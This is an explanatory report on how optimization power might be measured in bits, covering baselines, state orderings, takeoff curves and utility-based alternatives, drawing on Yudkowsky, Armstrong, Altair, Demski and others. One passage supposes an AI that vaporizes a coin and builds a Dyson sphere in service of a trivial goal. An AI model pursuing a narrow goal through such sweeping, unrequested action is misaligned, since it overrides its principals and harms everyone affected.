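# Measuring optimization power and the shapes of optimization curves

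## What must be specified before optimization can be measured

AI safety theorists use "optimization" broadly to mean any process that moves the world toward states that rank high on some criterion and would rarely arise by chance. Natural selection, a chess program and a crew building a house all count. The topic belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically. Much of the core theory appears in posts on the forum LessWrong, some still labeled as drafts. No formal definition of optimization is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, reports that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it, but that an exact definition has been hard to find.

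Alex Altair uses two examples set on Dynasys, an imaginary planet covered in fog. In the first, a mission drops many simple probes all over the planet. They roll far from where they landed and toward one another, because the surface under the fog has huge craters and the probes roll to the bottom. In the second, a later mission loads samples into a rocket, which flies them back to Earth. A probe would reach the crater floor almost regardless of what was inside it, but the rocket can't leave the ground unless its sensors, actuators, computers and cooling systems are all right.

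Yet both systems end up somewhere very particular out of an enormous number of possible places, and a simple criterion picks out each destination. The probes reach low ground, and the samples reach Earth. An observer who knew nothing about craters or rocketry could still tell that something other than random drift was going on. The rocket's result looks more impressive than the probes', but measuring either requires specifying a set of possible states, a ranking of them, and the probability each state would have had without optimization.

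### States, rankings and odds

The state space is the set of all states that a system could be in, where a state describes everything in the system at one moment. It needs enough detail to capture whatever affects the system's behaviour. For the crater, the possible shapes of the surface and some Newtonian mechanics are probably enough. The rocket needs a model detailed enough to describe how atoms might join into molecules, and the model must also include the launch site, the gravity of whatever the rocket flies past, and micrometeorites, though neither model needs to include the far side of Dynasys.

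A set of states, together with a rule that determines which state follows each one, is a dynamical system. The sequence of states it passes through from a given start is a trajectory. Some dynamical systems have an attractor, a state or set of states that trajectories tend toward, and the starting points of those trajectories make up its basin of attraction. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares this to a drainage basin, in which all the surface water flows toward the lowest point, and Altair's crater is both a drainage basin and a basin of attraction.

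The state ordering ranks the states from worse to better by some criterion, with ties allowed. In the crater example, lower positions are better. In the rocket example, states with the samples safe on Earth rank high and nearly all the others tie for last, though a few ranks could be added for states in which only part of the samples survives. Any two states must be comparable, because otherwise we couldn't always tell whether the system had done better than a given state. The ranking must also contain no cycles. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), an early and influential essay on the subject, gives a case from evolutionary biology in which allele A beats allele B, B beats C, and C beats A. A population going through this cycle keeps changing without making any overall progress.

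A state's rank also ignores what the state will lead to. Samples in a fuelled rocket on Dynasys rank no higher than samples that an explosion has scattered over the launch site, since in neither case are they on Earth. Prospects are left out because judging them requires a ranking of the outcomes a state might lead to, and the state ordering supplies that ranking.

Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* warns against calling the ordering a preference, because a ball rolling down a hill moves up an ordering even though there may be no one in the system to judge which states are better or worse. An ordering also doesn't specify how much better one state is than another. A utility function adds that information by assigning a number to each state.

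If the ordering need not be anyone's preference, an observer could rank whatever happened at the top and claim to have found a powerful optimizer. After thirty coin flips, for example, the observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly the resulting sequence. Yudkowsky answers this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by requiring that a statement of the supposed mind's goal and power shorten the total description of what one observes. The coin flips fail this test because stating the goal takes as long as listing the flips. The test deals well enough with goals invented after the fact. It helps less in choosing between two orderings that are both short and predictive, such as "the samples are on Earth" and "the nearer the samples are to Earth, the better", and that choice matters a good deal.

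The last thing to specify is the baseline distribution, the probabilities that states would have without the optimization being measured. Authors also call it the prior, the default or the measure. Someone who knows about the crater would expect to find a probe at the bottom, because things roll downhill. That is why Altair covers his planet, Dynasys, in fog. From outside, it looks like a rough sphere, and an observer would naturally expect a probe to stay roughly where it lands, so the baseline gives long journeys a low probability.

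There are several possible baselines for the rocket, and none is obviously correct. One could spread the probability evenly over all the space that contains both planets. One could assume that the fuel will release its energy, and treat every outcome that releases that much energy as equally likely. Or one could assume that the samples will follow some orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site, and spread the probability over those orbits. Each successive baseline assumes more knowledge of the system, which makes the flight's success less surprising. The amount of optimization in the flight is therefore defined only relative to a baseline, and a figure is incomplete without one.

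### Why improbability is counted in logarithms

With all three in hand, Yudkowsky's recipe is short. Take every state that ranks at least as high as the one the system reached. Add up their baseline probabilities and call the total *p*. Then

bits of optimization = log₂(1/*p*).

LessWrong's wiki entry *Optimization* (2024) gives the example of a result that a random draw would match or beat once in a million tries. That result has log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads come up one time in eight, so they score 3 bits. Half of the eight possible outcomes have at least two heads, so exactly two heads scores 1 bit. One head scores about 0.2 bits, and three tails score 0.

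One reason not to simply say "one in eight" is that raw odds soon become unmanageable. Yudkowsky gives the example of randomly shuffling the letters of a book in the hope of getting a play at least as good as Shakespeare's. A trillion shuffles would not come close to producing one. He also gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains on the order of 10²⁹ atoms, hardly any arrangements of which would make a car.

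The other reason, which matters more for drawing a curve, is that the probabilities of independent results multiply, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. If a system achieves two independent one-in-a-thousand results, chance would produce both about once in a million tries. Each result is worth about ten bits, so together they are worth about twenty. Bits can also be subtracted. The bits of a later state minus the bits of an earlier one give the relative optimization between them, provided that both are measured against the same baseline. One can then ask how many bits a system gained in a month.

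The score depends heavily on the baseline, as some invented figures for the crater show. If crater floors cover a thousandth of the surface of Dynasys, and the baseline makes a probe equally likely to be anywhere on the planet, a probe on a crater floor scores about 10 bits. If the observer then learns of the craters and expects nine in ten probes to finish at the bottom, the same probe in the same spot scores about 0.15 bits.

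### Three meanings of "optimization power"

Yudkowsky called the quantity log₂(1/*p*) "optimization power", and many writers have followed him. In this sense, the term describes how improbable a result is, so two equally good results have the same power even if one took an afternoon and the other took a million years.

Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes using "optimization power" to mean bits of optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, which is energy per unit of time. Altair renames the quantity Yudkowsky measured "absolute optimization". Dovetail's *Optimization* follows the same usage but notes that the terminology has not yet settled.

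In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" differently, to mean the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, which he sets against the system's resistance to improvement. This effort is an input, whereas bits measure output, whether counted as a total or a rate, and a lot of effort may produce very few bits. Power and effort are easy to confuse, and one reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to having thought sloppily about them "for years". That reader defined power as a mind's observable effects on the world, regardless of how it searches, and effort as something closer to the total computation used, which is the number of rounds of search times the computation each round takes.

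Suppose the rocket's safe return measures 40 bits against some agreed baseline, the flight takes eight months, and engineers spend two hundred working years improving the guidance computer. Yudkowsky's figure is 40 bits, Altair's is an average of 5 bits a month, and Bostrom's would start from the two hundred years. A slower trajectory that took sixteen months would halve Altair's figure without changing the other two. A second team of engineers that achieved nothing would increase the effort but not the number of bits.

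From here on, "bits of optimization" means log₂(1/*p*), and "optimization power" means bits gained per unit of time. An optimization curve plots bits against time, so its slope is the optimization power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom use "optimization power" in other senses, which this report uses only when discussing their arguments.

### Agents, algorithms and intelligence

Nothing so far requires an agent, something that represents a goal and picks its actions accordingly. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, and also a tree, even though a tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Dovetail accepts the awkward consequence that any simple system with an attractor qualifies, and treats agents as a more interesting subclass. Altair grants that solar flares probably qualify too. He keeps the definition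 broad because agents are the harder case, and he expects them to make more sense once there is an agreed account of optimization in general, though that remains to be seen. In the meantime, we learn rather little about a system from the label "optimizing system", and most of what we learn comes from measuring how many bits it gains, how fast, and against what baseline.

In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds, at least approximately, where an objective function takes its largest or smallest value within a permitted region. A computer running such a program is also an optimizing system, since its memory moves toward states that hold better and better answers. It is one of many kinds of optimizing system, and some, such as the crater, have no stored objective function.

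Intelligence is harder to separate from optimization power, because people often define it by results. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled a definition from the cognitive sciences, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, which gives the phrase yet another meaning. Yudkowsky instead defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so measuring it requires dividing the bits by the resources spent on them and also considering how many kinds of problem the system can handle. By that standard natural selection is stupid despite its results, because it needed millions of species and vast stretches of time. The chess computer Deep Blue also falls short, because it played formidable chess but could do nothing else.

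Readers of his essay pointed out the same gap. In one commenter's example, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can now steer the world far better than Einstein could, without having become any cleverer. Measuring a rate instead of a total doesn't close the gap. When a reader suggested bits per second in a 2012 discussion of the same essay, the objection was that such a measure grows with clock speed, and that nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by running it a billion times faster. That objection is sound for a measure of intelligence, but bits per second can still measure how fast a system is changing the world.

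### The missing vertical axis

Forecasters argue about how fast AI might change the world during takeoff, the period in which it goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. On a graph, a fast takeoff rises steeply, while a slow one climbs over years. Altair likens one of his example curves, which stays flat for a long time and then becomes nearly vertical, to a fast takeoff. His curve has a defined vertical axis. In takeoff debates, the horizontal axis is always time, but the vertical axis is often just "capability" or "intelligence", with no state space, ordering or baseline to define it.

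The same rocket flight can produce differently shaped optimization curves, depending on how states are ranked. Suppose the rocket flies from Dynasys to Earth at a steady speed. Under the picky ordering, in which the samples are either home or not, the curve stays at zero for the whole flight and jumps at touchdown. If states are instead ranked by distance from Earth, with a baseline that spreads the samples evenly through a sphere centred on Earth and reaching out to Dynasys, the curve rises from the start and keeps getting steeper. At the halfway point, only 1/8 of the sphere's volume is as close to Earth as the rocket is, which makes 3 bits. The share falls to 1/64 (6 bits) three quarters of the way along, and to 1/512 (9 bits) at seven eighths. Similarly, a forecaster who asks only whether an AI system can do a researcher's whole job may report a sudden jump, while another who asks how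 much of the job it can do reports years of steady progress by the same systems.

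## Counting bits: how rarely chance would do as well

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the system did. When a system has *N* equally likely states, and *k* of them are at least as good as the one reached, the measure is log₂(*N*/*k*).

If eight states are equally likely and none tie, all eight are at least as good as the worst, so a system that ends in the worst state scores log₂(8/8), or 0 bits. Four states are at least as good as the fifth from the bottom, so ending there scores log₂(8/4), or 1 bit. No other state is as good as the best, so reaching it scores log₂(8/1), or 3 bits. From worst to best, the scores are 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3. Each move up gains more than the one before, from 0.19 bits for the first to 1 bit for the last.

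The earlier example of three coin flips also has eight equally likely outcomes, but ranking them by number of heads gives only four ranks, which score 0, 0.19, 1 and 3 bits. These scores all appear among the eight above, because tied outcomes each get the score of the lowest place in their tie. For example, the three outcomes with two heads share places five to seven, so each gets the 1 bit for place five.

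### Order, addition and luck

The score depends only on how the agent ranks the states. If the agent values the eight states at 0 to 7, reaching the best one scores 3 bits, and it would still score 3 bits if that state's value rose to ten trillion. Similarly, a trader maximizing dollars and a trader maximizing the logarithm of dollars rank all sums of money the same way, so a given profit scores the same for both.

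Bits from independent problems add up, but a single ordering of all the combined outcomes can give fewer bits than that sum. If the three coins are three separate problems, each with the goal of getting heads, a throw of two heads and a tail earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits. If throws are ranked by their number of heads, the same throw earns only 1 bit, because throws with the tail on a different coin now count as equally good. Addition is exact only if an outcome has to match or beat the result on every problem separately. That rule leaves some pairs of outcomes incomparable, which a state ordering doesn't allow.

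Adding bits also makes a machine's total grow with use. A machine that gets 3 bits for each puzzle it solves has 300 after a hundred puzzles, though it is no better at puzzles than before. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, LessWrong, 2023) instead scores an action by the average bits of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one. This average also helps separate skill from luck.

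A blind draw scores above zero on average. The average is 1.09 bits for the eight equally likely states and 0.82 for three fair coins. If the states form a continuum, the baseline probability *p* of doing at least as well as a blind draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so log₂(1/*p*) averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Half of these draws score at least 1 bit, and one in 1,024 scores at least 10. Altair is uneasy about this and feels that an average state should score zero. Subtracting one score from another resolves this, because the relative optimization between two independent blind draws averages exactly zero.

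Averaging scores creates a worse problem, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2012. Suppose a system has an even chance of reaching the best of the eight states (3 bits) or the fifth from the bottom (1 bit). Its average score is 2 bits, the same as for reaching the second-best state with certainty. If the best state is worth ten trillion and the others only single digits, the gamble is far better than the second-best state. If the second-best state is instead worth ten trillion minus one, the gamble is far worse. The gamble and the second-best state both score 2 bits in either case. Armstrong also tried counting every possible gamble as a separate outcome. Reaching the best state with certainty is then one point in a continuum, so it has a baseline probability of zero and an infinite score.

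Armstrong's objection stands. An ordering of sure outcomes doesn't determine an ordering of gambles, so we can't rely on average bits to rank gambles. This is one reason to build measures based on utility.

### Surprise on the hypothesis that nobody is steering

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky interprets the number of bits as how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer. A 20-bit result would be as surprising as twenty heads in a row from a fair coin. Someone who watched the builders at work isn't surprised to find a house, but can still ask how surprising the house would have been without them.

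A result that would be improbable without an optimizer looks like evidence for one. In Yudkowsky's account, an observer uses some of that evidence to suppose that an optimizer exists, some to infer its goal, and some to estimate its power. The hypothesis should then explain the remaining evidence well, or preferably predict it in advance, and it should explain more evidence than was used to form it. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, since "it always lands heads" covers the facts without giving the coin a goal. Positing an optimizer is useful when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps leading to it.

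One commenter noticed a gap in this argument. The score uses the probability of doing *at least* this well, which is a tail area, like a p-value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, instead compares how probable the actual result is with and without an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

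The commenter granted that the inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but even then the evidence comes to fewer bits than the score. Suppose an optimizer's score could fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits with equal probability, and the states form a continuum. A 10-bit result is then about fifteen times as likely with an optimizer as without, which is roughly 4 bits of evidence, and each further bit of score adds one more bit of evidence. So the objection rules out reading the score directly as strength of evidence, but the score still measures how rare the result is.

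### Rare results that are easy to get

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Yudkowsky with two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task takes considerable work and the first takes only a few lines of code.

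Yudkowsky answered that the uniform string looks easy because a short program produces it, and a human thinks of that program with no apparent effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester that answers yes or no would find the uniform string harder to hit than the song. He calls the human sense of difficulty "impressiveness", and thinks it has to be built from the simpler notion of bits and a lot of knowledge about how humans search. For instance, Deep Blue's programmers count the program as one achievement, although it has to find good moves afresh in every game. People also give a high baseline probability to what seems obvious to them. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason many people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress, because machines still failed to find solutions that would be obvious to any human.

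A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gave a sharper version of Ord's case. One program receives two numbers and must find a third that, added to the first, gives the second. Another receives a logical formula and must set each variable to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method. We can choose the cases so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem. The subtraction program then scores as many bits as the one that solves a problem of great practical importance.

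Yudkowsky concedes that bits don't measure how hard a result was to find or how sophisticated the finder is, which is why the numbers feel wrong. He had already turned down a similar request from a reader who felt that climbing a single hill takes less power than finding the highest peak in a range. The roughness of the ground matters to a particular search method, and he wanted a measure that did not depend on the method.

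### The fool, the password and dividing by resources

The same difficulty arises with a person, as when the village idiot learns the password to a huge bank account. In Armstrong's own examples, an idiot king scores higher than a brilliant peasant, and a naive search program spread across the internet scores higher than a much better one running on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War. He doesn't count this as a fault, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system is in its actual situation, and the king is more powerful than the peasant.

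Yudkowsky distinguished raw bits from intelligence. His next essay, published a day after the measure, divides optimization power by the resources used and adds a requirement of breadth, giving "efficient cross-domain optimization". A senior AI researcher had once suggested to him measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought these belonged in the divisor, since they are resources the machine uses. The breadth requirement separates humans from specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

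Others shared his idea of counting the resources used. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), goes through a catalogue of 71 definitions compiled by Shane Legg. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in reaching goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum described it as rapidly finding an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

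Dividing bits by resources can mislead even in a simple case. Suppose a program draws states at random from a continuum and keeps the best one. A single draw averages 1.44 bits, a thousand draws about 11, and a million about 21, because each doubling of the number of draws adds only about one bit. The bits per draw therefore fall from 1.44 to 0.011 to 0.00002, and the program looks most efficient if it draws once and stops. The division gives a fair comparison only between systems that had the same budget or reached the same score.

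The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division for another reason. Resources come in many kinds, and he wanted a production function, an equation that relates output to each input separately and shows how much an extra unit of each adds. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the output when it is a hypothesis or a plan for rescuing an economy. A clever enough system might also skip the intermediate goods that an economist would count. Neither fully answered the other. The fool's case shows why the list of inputs matters, since he scores as unintelligent only if the password counts as one of his resources.

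In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter objected that a program which tries every possibility would get the maximum score, because the formula has no time limit. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and depends on what that system achieves. An AI that someone will destroy unless it produces something within a year gains nothing from a search that takes longer. The commenter largely accepted this, but added that running the same search for ten minutes or ten years gives different scores, so any score has to come with a deadline. That seems right, and a deadline is easy to supply.

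### Small scores with large consequences

Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, to power an endless investigation into whether the coin is really gone. Its score is slightly less than 1 bit, because without the AI the coin would have had a slightly better than even chance of not landing heads.

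The arithmetic is correct, and nothing the AI does can raise the score. But if states were ranked differently, for example by how much of the star's light the collectors catch, the same machine would score an enormous number of bits. The original score is low because chance would often satisfy the goal anyway, so it reveals very little about the machine. The objection still applies in full to using a system's score on its own goal to measure its effect on the world or its danger.

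Armstrong made the converse complaint that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, which would be no reason to fear it. A commenter replied that this is a property of the problem. If half of all possible plans already have at least a 99% chance of success, one bit is enough to get such a plan, and a hundred more bits can raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point.

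A more ambitious goal doesn't raise the score either. A machine that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet, and does, scores well. By Armstrong's account, the same machine would score worse if it wanted to compose the sonnet in the Andromeda galaxy, though he thought it would plausibly be more dangerous. Actually reaching Andromeda would raise its score because that result is much rarer, but a machine still stuck on Earth hasn't achieved it.

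### Endless search spaces

A programmer's complaint is that the number of possible solutions is often arbitrary or unlimited. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can. It prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores 33 bits. If the printer can handle twenty digits, the agent scores 66 bits for the same trivial answer. Now suppose the agent wants the largest number it can print and there is no limit on digits. Any number it prints, such as one million, scores 0 bits, because infinitely many numbers are better and only finitely many are worse.

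The remedy is to give the states probabilities that add up to one instead of counting them. Suppose that, without the agent, a number has one digit with probability 1/2, two digits with probability 1/4, three with 1/8 and so on, and that all numbers of the same length are equally likely. Printing 0 then has a baseline probability of 1/20 and scores 4.3 bits, and this score barely changes whether the printer's limit is ten digits, twenty or none. In the opposite game, a number of one million or more has at least seven digits, which has probability 1/64, so printing one million scores 6 bits. One reader suggested the Solomonoff prior as a general solution. It gives higher probability to outcomes that shorter programs can produce.

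This removes the infinities, but makes the measure depend entirely on the choice of probabilities. Even in a finite space, the measure is hard to calculate, because an exact score requires knowing the total baseline probability of better solutions that nobody has found. Random sampling can estimate the share for a 10-bit result, which turns up about once in a thousand draws, but a 40-bit result turns up only about once in a trillion. Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures will be out of reach for most real problems and offers the measure as a "gold standard" for thinking about cruder methods.

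### Choosing what would have happened anyway

Most of the remaining objections concern the baseline. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the baseline is all possible worlds, pressing the first button counts as vastly more optimization than pressing the second, although both are equally easy to press.

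The gap shrinks to 1 bit under a different baseline. If the alternative is somebody pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores 0. Nearly all the improbability came from such a button existing at all. Likewise, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a baseline that fits the place will give it more bits in the desert. But the commenter had foreseen this reply. In the commenter's view, finding the right baseline is the entire problem, because to know how likely a taco is in each place, one must already know what makes it easy or hard to get there, which is more or less what the measure was supposed to show.

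An absurd baseline gives absurd results. Another reader ranked the outcome "the laws of physics hold" first, above a vast number of different ways of breaking them. If these outcomes all count equally, every object in the universe is a superb optimizer, because they all achieve the top-ranked outcome. The sensible correction is to compare the outcome with what would have happened anyway. mattmacdermott's default distribution does this, but it can represent what one expects if the agent does nothing, what one expects if it takes some default action, or how things stood before it acted. These three baselines can differ greatly for the same agent in the same situation.

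Others in that discussion objected to using a baseline of beliefs at all. They argued that the more one knows about an optimizer, the less surprising its success becomes, so nothing would be an optimizer to an observer who knew everything. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's measure is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, so learning that there is one doesn't change it. He added that the measure quantifies optimization without defining it, just as objects have length but aren't defined as things that have length.

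For example, suppose an observer thinks a room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy if nobody puts a tidying robot in it. If the robot is put in and tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. The score is the same even if the observer knew in advance that the robot would succeed, but it would be higher if the observer had been surer that the room would stay untidy without the robot.

So the charge fails as stated, but the measure does stop working when the observer has complete knowledge. An observer who knew for certain that the room would have stayed untidy would give tidiness a baseline probability of zero, and the robot's score would be infinite. If the observer knew that the owner was about to tidy it anyway, the score would be 0. A finite positive score requires some uncertainty about what would have happened, or else a range of starting conditions over which to count. The controlled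 experiment proposed as a way to avoid talk of imagined worlds involves recording what happens in the messy room with the robot, then setting up the same room again and recording what happens without it. A single pair of runs can only show whether the robot made a difference. To get a figure such as 1 in 2,048, the experimenter would have to choose a set of many slightly different rooms and repeat the robot-free run in each.

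The experiment also assumes that one can remove the optimizer without changing anything else. Armstrong pointed out in 2012 that this assumption is problematic, because a full description of the world includes whether the optimizer is in it. The baseline covers worlds without the optimizer, whereas the result is a world with it, so someone has to decide which worlds count as the same apart from the optimizer. The room can be described as tidy or untidy without mentioning the robot, but it is much less clear what to leave out of the description when a system has changed nearly everything around it.

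Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, gives the most probing form of this objection, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. One might measure the friend's optimization against a baseline driver who turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route reaches the airport in time, arriving in time scores about 16 bits.

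But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. If one drew possible journeys from his actual beliefs, the turns would vary, but the car would reach the airport on time in nearly all of them, so the score would be close to zero. The baseline has to leave out the knowledge that the friend is trying to reach the airport, but keep what is known about the roads, the car and the traffic. How to do that may be obvious for a friend in a car, but Demski sees no general procedure, and suspects that any such procedure would need an "agency detector" to find what to leave out. He therefore regards the measure as a check on agents that one has already picked out, and doubts that it can find them.

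Yudkowsky's essay does not answer Demski. The measure works well for the robot, because anyone can carry the robot out of the room and see what happens, but it works badly for a system whose removal, even in imagination, requires deciding what the rest of the world would have been like without it.

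## Measures that use how much better an outcome is

Suppose a system could end in any of three equally likely states, and it reaches the middle one. Two of the three are at least that good, so the system scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. If the worst state is worth 0, the middle state 99 and the best state 100, the system has done almost as well as it could. If the middle state is worth only 1, the system has achieved almost nothing but still scores 0.58 bits. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel raise this kind of case in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* because they want a measure that scores the two situations differently.

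Numbers such as 0, 99 and 100 are utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy four conditions, one can assign each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the worst state has utility 0, a middle state 99 and the best state 100, the middle state is as good for that agent as a gamble with a 99% chance of the best state and a 1% chance of the worst.

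An agent's choices don't fix the zero or the unit of its utility scale. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a utility function *u* can be replaced with *au* + *b* for any positive *a* without changing the agent's choices. Temperature works the same way. 0, 99 and 100 degrees Celsius are 32, 210.2 and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the middle figure lies 99% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Only such ratios of differences are meaningful, so a measure of optimization that changes with the zero or unit partly reflects the choice of scale.

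### Growth in expected utility

Altair tried to include utilities in his measure long before he wrote his drafts on orderings. In *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), he compares two processes that reach the same utility, with the same share of the baseline probability above it. Both get the same number of bits, even though one had far better states available and missed them all, which seems less impressive. He therefore looked at how a process changes expected utility over time, and let the time interval shrink to zero to get the power at each instant.

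He wanted the power to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant power to mean exponentially rising expected utility, because he thought it natural for optimization processes to improve themselves and so get better and better returns.

The plain rate of change has the right sign, but a constant rate gives a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponentials, but it gets the sign wrong when expected utility is negative and falling, since a negative number divided by a negative number is positive. So Altair tentatively divided by the absolute value:

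power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|.

He disliked the absolute value because it felt ad hoc, and the formula is also undefined when expected utility is zero. A worse fault is that the result depends on where the utility scale's zero is. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 a day, the power is 0.1 per day. Adding 90 to every utility changes none of the agent's choices but lowers the power to 0.01 per day. Subtracting 10 instead makes the power undefined. The requirement of exponential growth has the same fault, because adding a constant to a curve that grows at a fixed percentage rate makes that rate vary.

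Altair responded in defence that utility might have a natural zero. An optimization process can't do anything without resources, so having none could count as zero. A commenter answered that this confuses how good the world is now with the means of improving it later. That seems right, since a charity that spends its last pound on a successful vaccination campaign has no resources left but has achieved more of its goal than ever before. The same commenter rejected the exponential requirement, and thought expected utility should grow exponentially only if optimization power itself is growing.

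Other readers proposed measuring how many standard deviations the expected utility of the agent's chosen option lies above the average for all its options. This formula needs no natural zero, because changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't change the result. Altair had already considered random action as a baseline and didn't think it correct. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no capability stays still. A forest fire also has no list of options to average.

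### Shares of utility and lengths of codes

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to stay closer to Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on the share of the baseline *probability* that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one reached. They use the share of the baseline *expected utility* that comes from those outcomes, with utility measured from the worst outcome. The score is again the logarithm of one over the share. Because the share is a ratio of utility differences, changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale doesn't change the score.

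They dropped the idea because the score is too sensitive to the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility changes every score. They wrote that this could make the score as low as one likes, but by their formula it moves the score toward Yudkowsky's, because when every real outcome is far better than the worst one, the differences between real outcomes barely affect the score. Their complaint still holds, since an event that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

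The measure also does badly on the case that prompted it. If three equally likely states are worth 0, 99 and 100, the middle and best states together account for the whole total, so the middle state scores 0 bits. It would also score 0 bits if it were worth 1. The best state scores 0.99 bits when the middle state is worth 99 but only 0.014 bits when the middle state is worth 1, though it should score higher in the second case because it is much better than the others.

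*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2021) connects utilities to bits in another way. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a probability model describes a state of probability *q* in log₂(1/*q*) bits. Wentworth turns a utility function into a probability model by making better states more probable. If each state's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, three states with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and their descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility saves one bit, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average description length.

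Wentworth borrows an example from Flint in which builders turn a pile of lumber into a house. Under a model that assigns high probability to a house, the finished house takes fewer bits to describe than the lumber did, so the builders have made the world more compressible.

The number of bits of optimization this method counts depends on the unit of utility. Multiplying the three utilities by ten doesn't change the agent's choices, but moving from the worst state to the best now saves 20 bits instead of 2. Wentworth himself noted that the multiplier can be chosen freely. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that his equivalence is exact but gives no useful measure, because the extra "bits" of one action over another are its extra units of utility. The equivalence does provide a way to read any goal as a description of how the world should look.

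### Six requirements and what they force

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted in *Optimisation Measures* (2023). A measure takes in a baseline distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action achieves, and a utility function, and gives out one number. They assume finitely many outcomes. In plain words, their six formal requirements are:

1. Small changes in the two distributions or in the utilities change the score only a little.
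2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. An action scores zero if it leaves expected utility where the baseline had it.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If a system chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

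They call the last requirement convex-linearity, which amounts to being able to score each outcome separately and then average the scores. They also informally require the measure to be interesting and not weird, meaning that we should learn something from it that we don't learn from expected utility.

Yudkowsky's bits, averaged over outcomes, satisfy the two rules about rescaling and the rule about averaging, but violate the others. Three equally likely states with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are enough to show Armstrong's complaint about gambles. Reaching the middle state for certain gives an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and best states gives an expected utility of 2 but an average score of 0.79 bits.

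The trouble is that the six requirements together leave very little besides expected utility. The proof is short. By linearity, the score of an action is the average of some numbers attached to the outcomes, so those numbers behave like a utility function. Since higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, the numbers rank every gamble exactly as the original utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the numbers are the original utilities with a new zero and unit. The baseline has to score zero, which fixes the new zero. So the score must be

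(expected utility achieved − expected utility of the baseline) / (some unit).

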